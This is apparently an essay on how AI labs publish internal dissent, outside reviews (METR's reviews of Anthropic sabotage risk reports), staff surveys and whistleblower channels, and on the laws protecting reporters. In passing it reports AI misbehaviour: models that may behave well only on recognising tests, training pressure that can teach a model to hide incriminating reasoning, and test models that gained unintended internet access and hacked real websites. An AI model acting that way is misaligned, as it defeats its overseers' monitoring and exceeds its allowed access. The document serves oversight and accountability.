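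Hubinger and Marks had said under their own names that they feared human extinction. The people who spoke to Mills stayed anonymous, although many of their claims were less dramatic, possibly because they discussed unreleased models, which are confidential. Even at a lab that welcomed criticism, staff might lose their jobs for describing test results to a journalist.

But confidentiality doesn't explain all of it. Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. Neither opinion reveals a trade secret. Perhaps staff at these labs feel free to say that AI could kill everyone, which their chief executives also say, but not that their own bosses are handling the danger badly. People in most industries avoid putting their names to criticism of their bosses, so this is only mild evidence that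 lab staff fear retaliation. Outsiders also can't tell whether the October dismissals made a difference, because nobody knows how many of the sources would have given their names in September.

OpenAI answered Mills by pointing to its new safety requirements. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". In the replies Mills reports, neither company denied that its unreleased models had been hard to control in tests. The companies may have a policy of not discussing such models, but if the sources were wrong, a denial would have been an easy way to reassure the public.

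## Disagreement printed in system cards and risk reports

Readers of Mills's article couldn't tell who her sources were or what each of them had seen. A lab can avoid both problems by printing its staff's criticism of a safety claim next to the claim. But the lab then usually controls the text, so outsiders have to ask whether it would have printed a harsher review unchanged.

Printed disagreement can take four forms:

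- In a signed dissent, a named employee rejects the report's conclusion.
- In an internal review, a team inside the lab looks for faults in the report but may still accept its conclusion.
- In a staff survey, employees whom readers can't identify answer set questions about a model.
- In an outside review, an organisation such as METR criticises the report with the lab's cooperation.

Anthropic has published an internal review, a staff survey and several outside reviews, but a signed dissent is harder to find. The two employees who signed the internal review agreed with the conclusion of the report they were criticising. The table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists no section for dissenting views. OpenAI and Google have given METR non-public information, but that is outside scrutiny rather than disagreement among their own staff.

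### The pilot report of October 2025

Anthropic's policy at the time required a written safety argument for models more capable than any it had yet built. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) practised writing one for Claude Opus 4. They assessed the risk that the model would contribute to a later catastrophe through its own harmful actions, which they called sabotage, and concluded that it was "very low, but not fully negligible". Bowman (2025) writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the work took about six months and required talking to hundreds of people.

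METR and Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the drafts, including the passages that Anthropic withheld from the public. The Stress-Testing team critiques the company's risk assessments, and Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger signed its review. Bowman said that the team checked the facts, analyzed many of the results itself, and disagreed with some of the framing but not with the conclusion.

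Hubinger said publicly in September 2026 that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He was evidently willing, at least by then, to say unwelcome things about his employer, so his agreement that Opus 4 posed little risk is more convincing than the same statement from an unknown employee.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also accepted that the risk was low. METR classed an objection as critical if it was likely to change the report's main conclusion. The final review has nine minor objections, three significant ones and no critical ones. METR thought Anthropic was too confident that the model's written reasoning would reveal bad intentions, and too confident that the model's good behaviour in safety tests wasn't merely a result of recognising them as tests. It also wanted to know how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of certain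 kinds of sabotage. These doubts didn't change METR's overall view, mainly because Opus 4 had limited abilities and METR had experience with earlier models.

An earlier version of METR's review had 17 minor objections and six significant ones. Anthropic addressed some by changing the report or explaining itself, and METR added some new ones. A reader who sees only the final list will therefore underestimate how much METR found wrong with the draft and how much Anthropic did about it.

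METR's questions also exposed a factual mistake. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Bowman and colleagues write that the drafting and reviews also supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models. These changes are better evidence that the criticism wasn't staged than the tone of the reviews is.

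METR could verify only part of what Anthropic told it. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers to its questions. Anthropic agreed and called for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person when it published. That person's account was broadly consistent with the company's. Such interviews are a good idea, but they depend on staff feeling safe to talk to METR, and OpenAI's later dismissal of its own contact with METR probably made staff feel less safe.

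The report's authors answered both reviews in general terms. They largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern, and they thought more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements. They listed some possible improvements in an appendix and published without waiting for a consensus. Their announcement doesn't say which concerns they rejected, which makes it harder to check later who was right.

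Anthropic probably risked little by printing the two reviews. Anthropic (2025) noted in the report that Opus 4 hadn't reached the capability threshold at which the company's policy would rely on such a document. The model had also been on the market since May, so no reviewer could have delayed its release. Both reviews supported the report's conclusion, so a lab with something to hide might have been just as willing to print them. In Anthropic's favour, it asked METR for public comments in August, before it could know what they would be. It also had the right to check METR's text for confidential information but changed nothing.

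### The survey of 16 employees

Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was a harder case. Anthropic's policy required stronger safety arguments once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests for this ability that they could no longer rule it out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

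The 16 people surveyed were asked whether, with three months of improvements to the tools around it, the model was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers and reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In the system card's summary of the results, Anthropic wrote that "0 of 16" believed the model could be made into a replacement.

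Anthropic had a good reason to ask again, because several of the five had given other answers that didn't fit, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic also printed the original answers. Otherwise, outsiders would not have known that anyone had changed their mind.

But in March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) argued that "0 of 16" somewhat overstated the result and that the follow-up might have pressured people to change their answers. In May, METR revealed that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't say.

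METR had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, which did not suggest strong pressure. But even a friendly follow-up would have biased the result, because Anthropic reported following up only with people who had rated the model highly. Some of the other 11 may also have misunderstood the question, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold than Anthropic meant. Nobody corrected any such mistakes, so the corrections could only make the model look less capable.

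METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found further problems:

- The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have produced the same result as 16 people who put it at 1%.
- The survey's title and first line told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. The key question stood under a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which may have nudged people towards a no.
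- Sixteen people is a small sample. If one in ten of Anthropic's technical staff thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would still miss all of them about 19% of the time.

METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and an answer option such as "very unlikely" (below 1%). It also wanted Anthropic to describe how much experience each participant had with the model. That would help readers interpret the results, because Anthropic had deliberately included people who weren't heavy users. Heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but people who rarely use a model know less about what it can do.

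METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It based this largely on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. METR thought Anthropic had reached the right conclusion with a weak argument, but someone who read only that it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate might conclude that it thought the model was dangerous.

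Anthropic itself described the case for ruling out the threshold as "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also prepared the kind of risk report it would have had to produce if the model had crossed the threshold, so the uncertainty had some practical effect.

One big advantage of a survey over open letters and resignations is that it asks people who would not have spoken up otherwise. An employee who answers "unlikely" tells outsiders more than one who stays silent. But Anthropic could identify the people who gave worrying answers, since it contacted them, while readers couldn't identify anyone. It would be better for candor if an outside body collected the answers and asked any follow-up questions, so that the company saw only the totals.

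### Who gets to read the internal criticism

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff feedback on a draft risk report goes first to the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy, then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company asks for comments on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and may use them to improve the draft.

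The board and the trust normally learn of the decision after the executives have made it. They have to approve the report only if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models make its contribution to the risk relatively small.

The policy doesn't commit the company to publishing the internal feedback or sharing it with the employees (at least 200) who get the unredacted report. Those employees could notice that a published report leaves out an important fact, but they might not know that the reviewers had rejected its conclusion. Those who spot a breach of the policy can report it anonymously inside the company.

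Anthropic's internal reviewers kept writing reviews after the pilot. METR received a draft of the Stress-Testing team's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, and later an internal review of the February risk report. It listed both as non-public evidence, so other outsiders knew that the reviews existed but not what was in them.

An outsider who knows that a lab has reviewed a safety claim internally, but can't read the review, should become somewhat less confident in the claim, though not much less. Suppose that 70 of a lab's 100 safety claims are sound, and that its internal reviewers endorse 90% of the sound claims and 30% of the unsound ones. They will endorse 72 claims, of which 63 are sound, so reading an endorsement should raise an outsider's confidence from 70% to about 88%. They will reject the other 28, of which only seven are sound. Now suppose that the lab prints none of the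 rejections and only half of the endorsements, because the rest contain too many trade secrets. About 60% of the 64 claims without a printed review are sound, so an outsider's confidence in one of them should fall from 70% to about 60%.

If the lab printed every review, whatever its verdict, outsiders would no longer have to guess. The policy comes closer to this with outside reviewers. They can't disclose confidential information, but Anthropic promises not to restrict what else they publish, including complaints about how it treated them during the review. They can't have a financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve them.

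In practice, Anthropic has still had the power to veto reviews. It could have vetoed METR's reviews in March and May 2026, before this version of the policy took effect, and the review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes in October 2026, three months after the policy took effect. It vetoed none of the three. Perhaps Anthropic thinks the promise applies only to full reviews under the policy, not to a review of one section. Either way, a reviewer who knows the lab can suppress the whole text has a reason to soften it, and readers can't tell whether the reviewer did.

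Outside reviewers can give readers a reason to doubt that a company's redactions hide something embarrassing. METR read all five passages that Anthropic had removed from the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and judged that revealing them would have harmed the company without telling the public much more about the risk. It had only small complaints; for example, it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside.

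### When the lab criticises itself

Labs also publish unflattering facts when no dissenter is involved. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that contractors had held a very large number of conversations with its models while filters against biological weapons were off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company thought this was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. But Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and admitted to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

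METR could not have caught this mistake in its published objections to the February report, because its review covered automated research and not the sections on chemical and biological weapons. A printed review offers little reassurance about the parts of a report that the reviewer didn't examine.

The August report contained more admissions, including some about mistakes in training. In a separate post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic blamed two incidents partly on a failure of operational security and partly on its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions. OpenAI made a similar admission about GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought.

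Admissions like these are fairly credible, since a lab has little reason to invent embarrassing facts about itself. They also make it easier for outsiders to argue with the lab. But the lab still decides how much weight its report gives each one. OpenAI can report that Astra reveals less in its reasoning and still present the fall in flagged behaviour as good news. A dissenting employee might say that the fall is nearly worthless as a finding because Astra reveals less. OpenAI has no incentive to make that argument, whether or not it is right.

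Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was pleasantly surprised by how much Anthropic disclosed in its August report, assuming it wasn't leaving out the worst. But he thought the company repeatedly conceded versions of his objections without changing its conclusions. For example, Anthropic argued that it would probably notice if its models misbehaved seriously. Mowshowitz replied that it had failed to notice when models in one of its tests gained unintended access to the internet and, in three cases, hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its past tests.

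The August report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. According to Mowshowitz, the review includes one of his own concerns, that a company which knows what it will measure is likely to end up managing the measurement. A model doesn't need a salary or a reference, so its review might be franker than an employee's. But Anthropic trained Claude, and a company can generate as many reviews as it likes and print the one it prefers. Outsiders would learn more if Anthropic published the exact instructions and every review Claude produced.

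### Making a printed dissent hard to fake

Outsiders can trust a printed dissent more if they know who wrote it. They can then judge the authors' expertise, ask them questions after they leave the company, and see whether their careers suffer. Authors who sign a dissent about something harmless also risk their own reputations. But naming the authors makes it easier to retaliate against them, so some of the best-informed critics will refuse to sign.

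Managers should be able to remove confidential details from a review but not change its argument. Even in the pilot, Anthropic prepared a redacted version of its internal review and let METR see that version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which already receives the internal feedback, could confirm that a published review matches the original in substance. If a review were too sensitive to publish, the trust could still tell the public whether the reviewers had accepted the report's conclusion.

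The lab should also reply to each objection and say which ones it rejects. A general statement that the authors largely agree with their critics is hard to prove wrong. If the lab rejects a specific objection and the critic later proves right, outsiders can hold that against the lab the next time it dismisses a warning.

Finally, readers need a record of what changed, and METR has a good method for providing one. It reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report before and after Anthropic revised it in response to METR's criticism, and published both reviews. The later review dropped two significant objections and six minor ones, which METR listed. METR (2026) recommends that people read the earlier review, so Anthropic's corrections don't erase the original criticism. METR did the same in May, when it expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted survey answer.

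Measured against these four requirements, the three kinds of criticism that Anthropic has published compare as follows:

| | Named authors | Control by the lab | Reply | Record of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review of the pilot report, 2025 | Two employees | Anthropic prepared a redacted version | General, with some concerns rejected | Described in general terms |
| Staff survey on Opus 4.6, February 2026 | None | Anthropic wrote the questions and the summary | Private conversations with five people | First answers printed alongside the final result |
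| METR's review, May 2026 | METR as an organisation | Anthropic could redact or veto it and did neither | Corrections that METR expected | Two versions and a list of differences |

A lab could meet all four requirements and still mislead people if it read each dissent before deciding whether to print it. It would then print the mild ones in full, with names and replies, and withhold the rest. A promise to publish the internal review of the next risk report, made before anyone has written the review, would be much riskier for a lab that expects its reviewers to reject the report's conclusion.

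## Anonymous reporting channels and whistleblower law

A lab that publishes an internal review lets outsiders read at least part of the argument, while an anonymous reporting channel normally shows them none of it. An employee who files a concern hopes the lab will fix the problem without learning who complained, and if it does, outsiders never hear about it. They can see the channel's rules if the lab publishes them, and perhaps the number of reports. A channel that catches every problem early therefore looks much the same to outsiders as one that employees are afraid to use.

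### How a report travels through Anthropic

An Anthropic engineer might think the company has left a dangerous internal model out of a risk report that should have covered it. Anthropic published its rules for such complaints in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders who want to raise concerns, summarises the rules in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

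Employees and board members can file a report, and apparently research partners and outside evaluators can too. The engineer can give a name or use an anonymous hotline from NAVEX, the largest provider of such systems. These hotlines usually let people log in again with a password, so that investigators can ask questions without knowing who is answering. But a hotline can't hide details in the report that point to the person who filed it. If only four people knew about the missing model, Anthropic would have at least a one-in-four chance of guessing who complained.

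By default, a staff member's report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. This is awkward because the officer and the chief executive approve the risk reports. Under version 3.4 of the policy, however, Anthropic gives staff a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer.

Under the December rules, a complaint about the officer's own conduct goes to Anthropic's president. Version 3.4 requires at least one recipient to be a board member. The president, Daniela Amodei, is the chief executive's sister and has sat on the board, so Anthropic could satisfy this requirement without involving anyone outside its leadership.

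Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any problem it confirms, document the report and its findings, and protect the engineer from retaliation. Its quarterly updates to the board cover all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. This is a useful safeguard because executives could otherwise keep a complaint from the board by dismissing it.

### What the policy leaves out

The channel covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, so it does not cover an employee's concern that the policy itself is too weak. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published when AIWI wrote. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also mentions an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, but it describes only the breach channel as anonymous.

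The scope also shrinks whenever Anthropic relaxes the policy. Now that the company has dropped its implied promise to pause, an employee who thinks it is pressing ahead despite unacceptable risks has to find some other breach to report, such as a missing justification in a risk report. Missing a goal in Anthropic's published safety roadmap is not a breach as long as the next risk report discusses it, because the policy describes these goals as "not hard commitments".

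The policy has no separate route for complaints about the chief executive and sets no deadline for an investigation. It also doesn't promise that the engineer will hear the result or be able to appeal. Under the most generous option in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), a questionnaire for labs, the company acknowledges a report within 7 days and reaches an outcome within 90, and the employee may go to the board or to regulators if it misses a deadline. Anthropic's policy names no recipient outside the company, although the 2024 right-to-warn letter had called for one.

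About once a year, Anthropic will commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The policy doesn't promise that the reviewer will check the hotline's records and publish the totals, though outsiders would learn much more from that than from the rules.

### OpenAI and the other labs

OpenAI published its reporting policy in October 2024, a few months after the scandal over its exit agreements. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the policy has since grown from 3 pages to 13 and is the most comprehensive at any leading lab. It has a separate category for AI safety concerns, with examples such as unsafe outputs and gaps in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Staff can therefore report a danger without identifying a rule that the company has broken.

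OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. In cases of retaliation, discrimination or harassment, it checks again 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations and found that the new policy at least partly met eight of them, though OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when it received them. The policy still doesn't explain how independent the compliance team is from executives, or what people can do if they disagree with an outcome. It also doesn't make the promises against retaliation legally binding. Most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, so a non-binding promise may offer little protection in court.

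Even a good policy doesn't show how a lab treats the concerns that reach it. Two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI's policy seems to cover that warning, but outsiders don't know whether the employees filed a formal report or whether one would have made any difference.

| Lab | Published reporting policy, as of January 2026 | Governance grade, July 2026 |
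|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Only for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | B |
| OpenAI | Yes | C |
| Google DeepMind | None, or only fragments | C− |
| Meta | None, or only fragments | D+ |
| xAI | None, or only fragments | F |
| Mistral | None, or only fragments | F |

The grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts assessed nine companies. Three of the four indicators behind the governance grade concern whistleblowing: how open the policy is, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The fourth is the company's structure and mandate. Anthropic's published policy is much narrower than OpenAI's, so its higher grade may come from its structure or its record with whistleblowers.

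Meta's policy got reasonable scores for quality, but the index criticises the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. An outsider who read only the policy would have formed too good an impression of Meta. The index found no clear whistleblowing channel at the Chinese labs Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

An earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), scored eight labs on whether they protect staff who report that the company intentionally deceived evaluators, regulators or the public, or suppressed test results. Two labs scored 8 and the other six scored zero, but one of those six scored 10 for protecting people who report AI risks to government safety bodies. A policy can therefore look strong without clearly protecting an employee who reports that a safety claim is false.

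Some of the more reassuring details come only from the labs. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), at least two of them said that their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without anyone's approval, but outsiders can't check that either.

### Do more reports mean more trouble?

Other industries have much more experience with hotlines. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, used NAVEX's records to analyse nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed American companies. They could see the type of complaint, how much information each report contained and how management handled it, but not names or the reports' text.

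Stubben and Welch tested whether companies that receive more reports get into more legal trouble afterwards. These companies should face more fines and lawsuits if reports mainly reflect how much is going wrong, but fewer if reports help managers fix problems early. The study found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), the pair's summary of an earlier version, gives the size of the effect. Companies whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average company and one that uses its hotline more than five-sixths of companies do.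 Companies with weak corporate governance used their hotlines less, as did those with more of the accounting adjustments that managers can use to make profits look better.

The study doesn't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. The results also may not apply to catastrophic risks. About 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment, and only 8% concerned workplace safety. Lawsuits are common enough to count, whereas an AI catastrophe would appear in such data only when it was too late to prevent. But the study is a good reason not to hold a large number of reports against a lab.

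### How to read a count of zero

When a lab receives no internal safety reports, its staff may have seen nothing wrong or may have been afraid to report what they saw. Suppose staff at one lab notice an average of two serious safety problems a quarter and report half of them, while staff at another notice an average of 20 and report one in twenty. Both labs receive an average of one report a quarter, and if problems arise at random, each will receive none in about 37% of quarters. An outsider who sees only the number of reports can't tell the two labs apart, even though staff at the second notice ten times as many problems.

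Totals that combine all complaints are even less useful. Accounting complaints made up only 0.7% of the reports that Stubben and Welch studied, although accounting was the reason the law required hotlines. If safety complaints were equally rare, a lab with 100 reports a year would expect fewer than one about safety.

Staff have some reason to fear retaliation if they complain internally. According to AIWI, 75% of successful whistleblowers to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2021 had first complained inside their company, as had 95% of those in the retaliation cases the SEC documented. If both figures described the same group of people, those who complained internally would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as those who didn't. The groups differ, so this is only a rough guide, but some gap is plausible because employers can hardly punish people for complaints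 they don't know about.

AI staff told AIWI of similar fears. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that many insiders didn't know about or understand their company's channel. One insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI campaigns for better channels and may hear mostly from people unhappy with theirs. Still, a lab could easily check whether its own staff feel the same way.

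Several figures together would give outsiders a better idea of whether few reports mean safety or fear:

| Figure | Encouraging result | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per employee, by type | A steady number about safety, including minor concerns | A lab could raise it by inviting trivial complaints |
| Share substantiated | A fair number confirmed, but not nearly all | The lab decides what counts as substantiated, and a very high share may mean that people report only when they are certain |
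| Time to close | Weeks rather than many months | A lab can close cases quickly by dismissing them |
| Retaliation claims, and share of reporters who later left | Few, even though many people gave their names | Few people may have reported at all, or the punishment was too subtle to prove |
| Staff who know the channel and would use it | Most of them, in an anonymous survey | Frightened staff may not trust the survey either |

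Both labs in the example have the same number of reports, but a survey would probably find far fewer people at the second lab willing to use the channel. A high share of anonymous reports would also suggest that people were reluctant to use it.

According to AIWI's page, no major AI company publishes such figures. The page cites a study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics about whistleblowing cases, so confidentiality is a weak reason for withholding them. A lab with thousands of employees could announce, without exposing anyone, that it had received eleven safety reports and substantiated four. Anthropic has already informally given METR some information about how staff use its reporting channel.

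### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to people who use it. AIWI adds that developers must report to officers and directors every quarter and remind staff of their rights every year. OpenAI doesn't explicitly promise any of these updates or reminders in its published policy, although it may provide them in practice.

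SB 53 protects employees who report a danger when they have reasonable cause to believe that their company poses a substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects employees who report a breach of the law. An employee who tells the state's attorney general that a safety claim is a lie can therefore be protected.

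SB 53 protects only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The law protects reports to authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act, but not statements to the public. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pre-training and announced his concerns on X, would probably have met neither the job requirement nor the reporting requirement. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual anonymised summary of reports from covered employees, which should give outsiders at least some totals.

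These protections may not last. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft federal law that would override state AI laws.

An EU directive requires organisations with 50 or more staff to have internal reporting channels, according to U4's *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms*. The directive also covers breaches of the EU's AI Act. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online tool that lets people anonymously report suspected breaches to its AI Office and answer follow-up questions. Unlike SB 53, the directive protects some people who go public, for instance after the authorities have failed to act. It is less clear how much the directive helps an employee in San Francisco.

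The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress was still arguing over that bill in mid-November (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*), and the protections do not appear to have become law by early December.

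In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) consider Grassley's act the strongest proposal so far but think it leaves gaps. The act would protect employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law. They give the example of an OpenAI employee who warned the government about the risk of the Hugging Face hack before it happened, and think it unclear whether current law would have protected that person. SB 53 might not have, because a break-in at one company falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

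Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. A whistleblower law would let her take her case to court, but the court would still have to determine why the company fired her.

#### Anthropic as a listed company

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, which brought its staff under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act requires listed companies to have a confidential channel for complaints about accounting. It also protects employees who report suspected shareholder fraud, even if they report it to their own managers. The later Dodd-Frank Act offers stronger remedies, but the Supreme Court has ruled that these apply only to people who have reported to the SEC.

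These laws don't mention AI safety, but Anthropic now makes claims to investors, as well as to the public, about the risks of its models. An employee who reasonably believes that the company is misleading investors about those risks may have federal protection for reporting it. That protection doesn't extend to an employee who thinks Anthropic is taking reckless risks but describing them honestly. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, includes SEC scrutiny of AI disclosures among the risks companies face, even though the agency has been bringing fewer cases.

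The listing may matter more for how staff can sell their shares. Once any restrictions on early sales end, employees can sell vested shares on the stock market without waiting for the company to organise a sale. Anthropic then can't penalise critics by excluding them from company-organised sales, as OpenAI could under its old terms.

### When tolerance is compulsory

Legal protection makes it safer to speak out, so outsiders learn more about a lab's safety claims. But if the law forbids a lab to punish its critics, outsiders can infer less about the lab from its tolerance of dissent.

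The earlier example of open and closed labs shows the trade-off. When outsiders thought a lab equally likely to be open or closed, silence raised their confidence in a safety claim from 70% to 77%, and visible dissent raised their estimate of the chance that the lab was open from 50% to 83%. If a law made staff at closed labs speak as freely as those at open ones, silence would raise confidence in the claim to 84% instead. But dissent would no longer help outsiders tell which labs would have tolerated it without the law, so their estimate of the chance that a lab was one of these would stay at 50%.

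This is usually a good trade for outsiders, who care about a lab's tolerance mainly because it helps them judge its claims. But a lab might respond to the law by showing test results to fewer people. If this halved the chance that staff object to an unsound claim, silence would again raise confidence only to 75%, slightly less than with no law. Whistleblower laws therefore work better alongside rules about what staff get to see.

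A lab can still distinguish itself by doing more than the law requires. AIWI credits Anthropic with being the first to publish a reporting policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That is a little generous, because SB 53 was two weeks from taking effect. But the law doesn't require labs to publish the rules of their reporting channels, and Anthropic had promised staff an anonymous channel before California required one. OpenAI doesn't restrict its anonymous channel to the employees SB 53 covers.

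Outsiders now learn little about Anthropic from the fact that it gives its board quarterly updates, because SB 53 requires something similar. They learn more from its promise not to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public, since SB 53 doesn't protect people who do that.

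## Formal dissent procedures in government and engineering

Whistleblower laws protect people who object, but they mostly don't specify what an institution must do about the objection. Some parts of the US government have had rules on that for about half a century. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, created its procedure in about 1976, apparently because some of its staff had publicly raised technical concerns, according to a history by the NRC. The State Department's procedure dates from the Vietnam War. NASA adopted its own after two shuttle accidents killed 14 people.

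### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff can use a process called non-concurrence to object to a draft. For example, several people have to sign off on a draft inspection report, and anyone who still disagrees after discussing it can refuse to sign and fill in a form. The agency must then respond in writing, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #194*.

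A Differing Professional Opinion, by contrast, challenges a position that the agency has already adopted. Under the current rules of the NRC (2023), it works like this:

1. The employee files a form describing the agency's position, the disagreement and the likely consequences if nothing changes. A manager can file for someone who wants to stay unnamed, but the procedure excludes fully anonymous complaints.
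2. A programme manager has 10 business days to screen the form and can spend another 10 trying to get the two sides to agree informally.
3. The agency takes up to 10 days to appoint a panel, normally of three experts, including one from a list the employee may supply. As far as possible, none of them should have helped to form the disputed position. They have 75 days to report, and their advice isn't binding.
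4. The head of the office that produced the disputed document, or a deputy, decides within 30 days and gives written reasons.
5. The employee has 15 days to appeal to the agency's most senior staff official, or to the commissioners if the office reports to them. The appeal should take no more than 77 days.
6. When the case closes, the manager who decided it also decides whether to publish the file, whatever the employee prefers. Anyone can request the file under the freedom of information law.

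These deadlines are goals that officials can extend. An employee who uses every step can expect to wait up to 227 business days, or about 11 months.

The panel is fairly independent, but the decision-maker usually runs the office whose position is in dispute. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* also argues that an employee who can nominate only one of three panel members will never have a sympathetic majority. That is true, but a panel with a majority chosen by the employee wouldn't be neutral either.

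Publishing the record of a dissent can work well. In a 2017 case about an approval the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had given a plant owner, the panel reviewing the objections reported on 5 June, the office director decided on 28 June, and the NRC published the objections, the report and the decision on 21 July. Outsiders could then compare the panel's reasoning with the director's.

The NRC also numbers these cases in order. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018), Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, used the numbers to work out that staff file fewer than a dozen cases a year. Someone who finds cases 1, 2 and 4 in the NRC's public library can also infer that case 3 exists.

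#### How users fared

The agency has surveyed its staff about dissent since the 1990s. Its own study of reprisals, which it released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), collects the main results:

| Survey | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Is the climate for filing a differing opinion favourable? | 25% yes, 40% no |
| 1998 and 2015 | Is it safe to speak up? | Yes: 45%, then 77% |
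| 2002 and 2015 | Can the truth go up the chain of command without reprisal? | Yes: 37%, then 64% |
| 2015 | Does using either procedure harm a career? | About a third yes, about half don't know |
| 2015 | Would you use them? | About 62% yes, 15% no |

Some respondents in 1994 called filing "suicidal to your career". The later improvement was large, but it had stopped by 2009, and the agency changed in many other ways over those years. Of the roughly 15% who would not use the procedures in 2015, 82% said they feared negative consequences, so fear deterred about one employee in eight.

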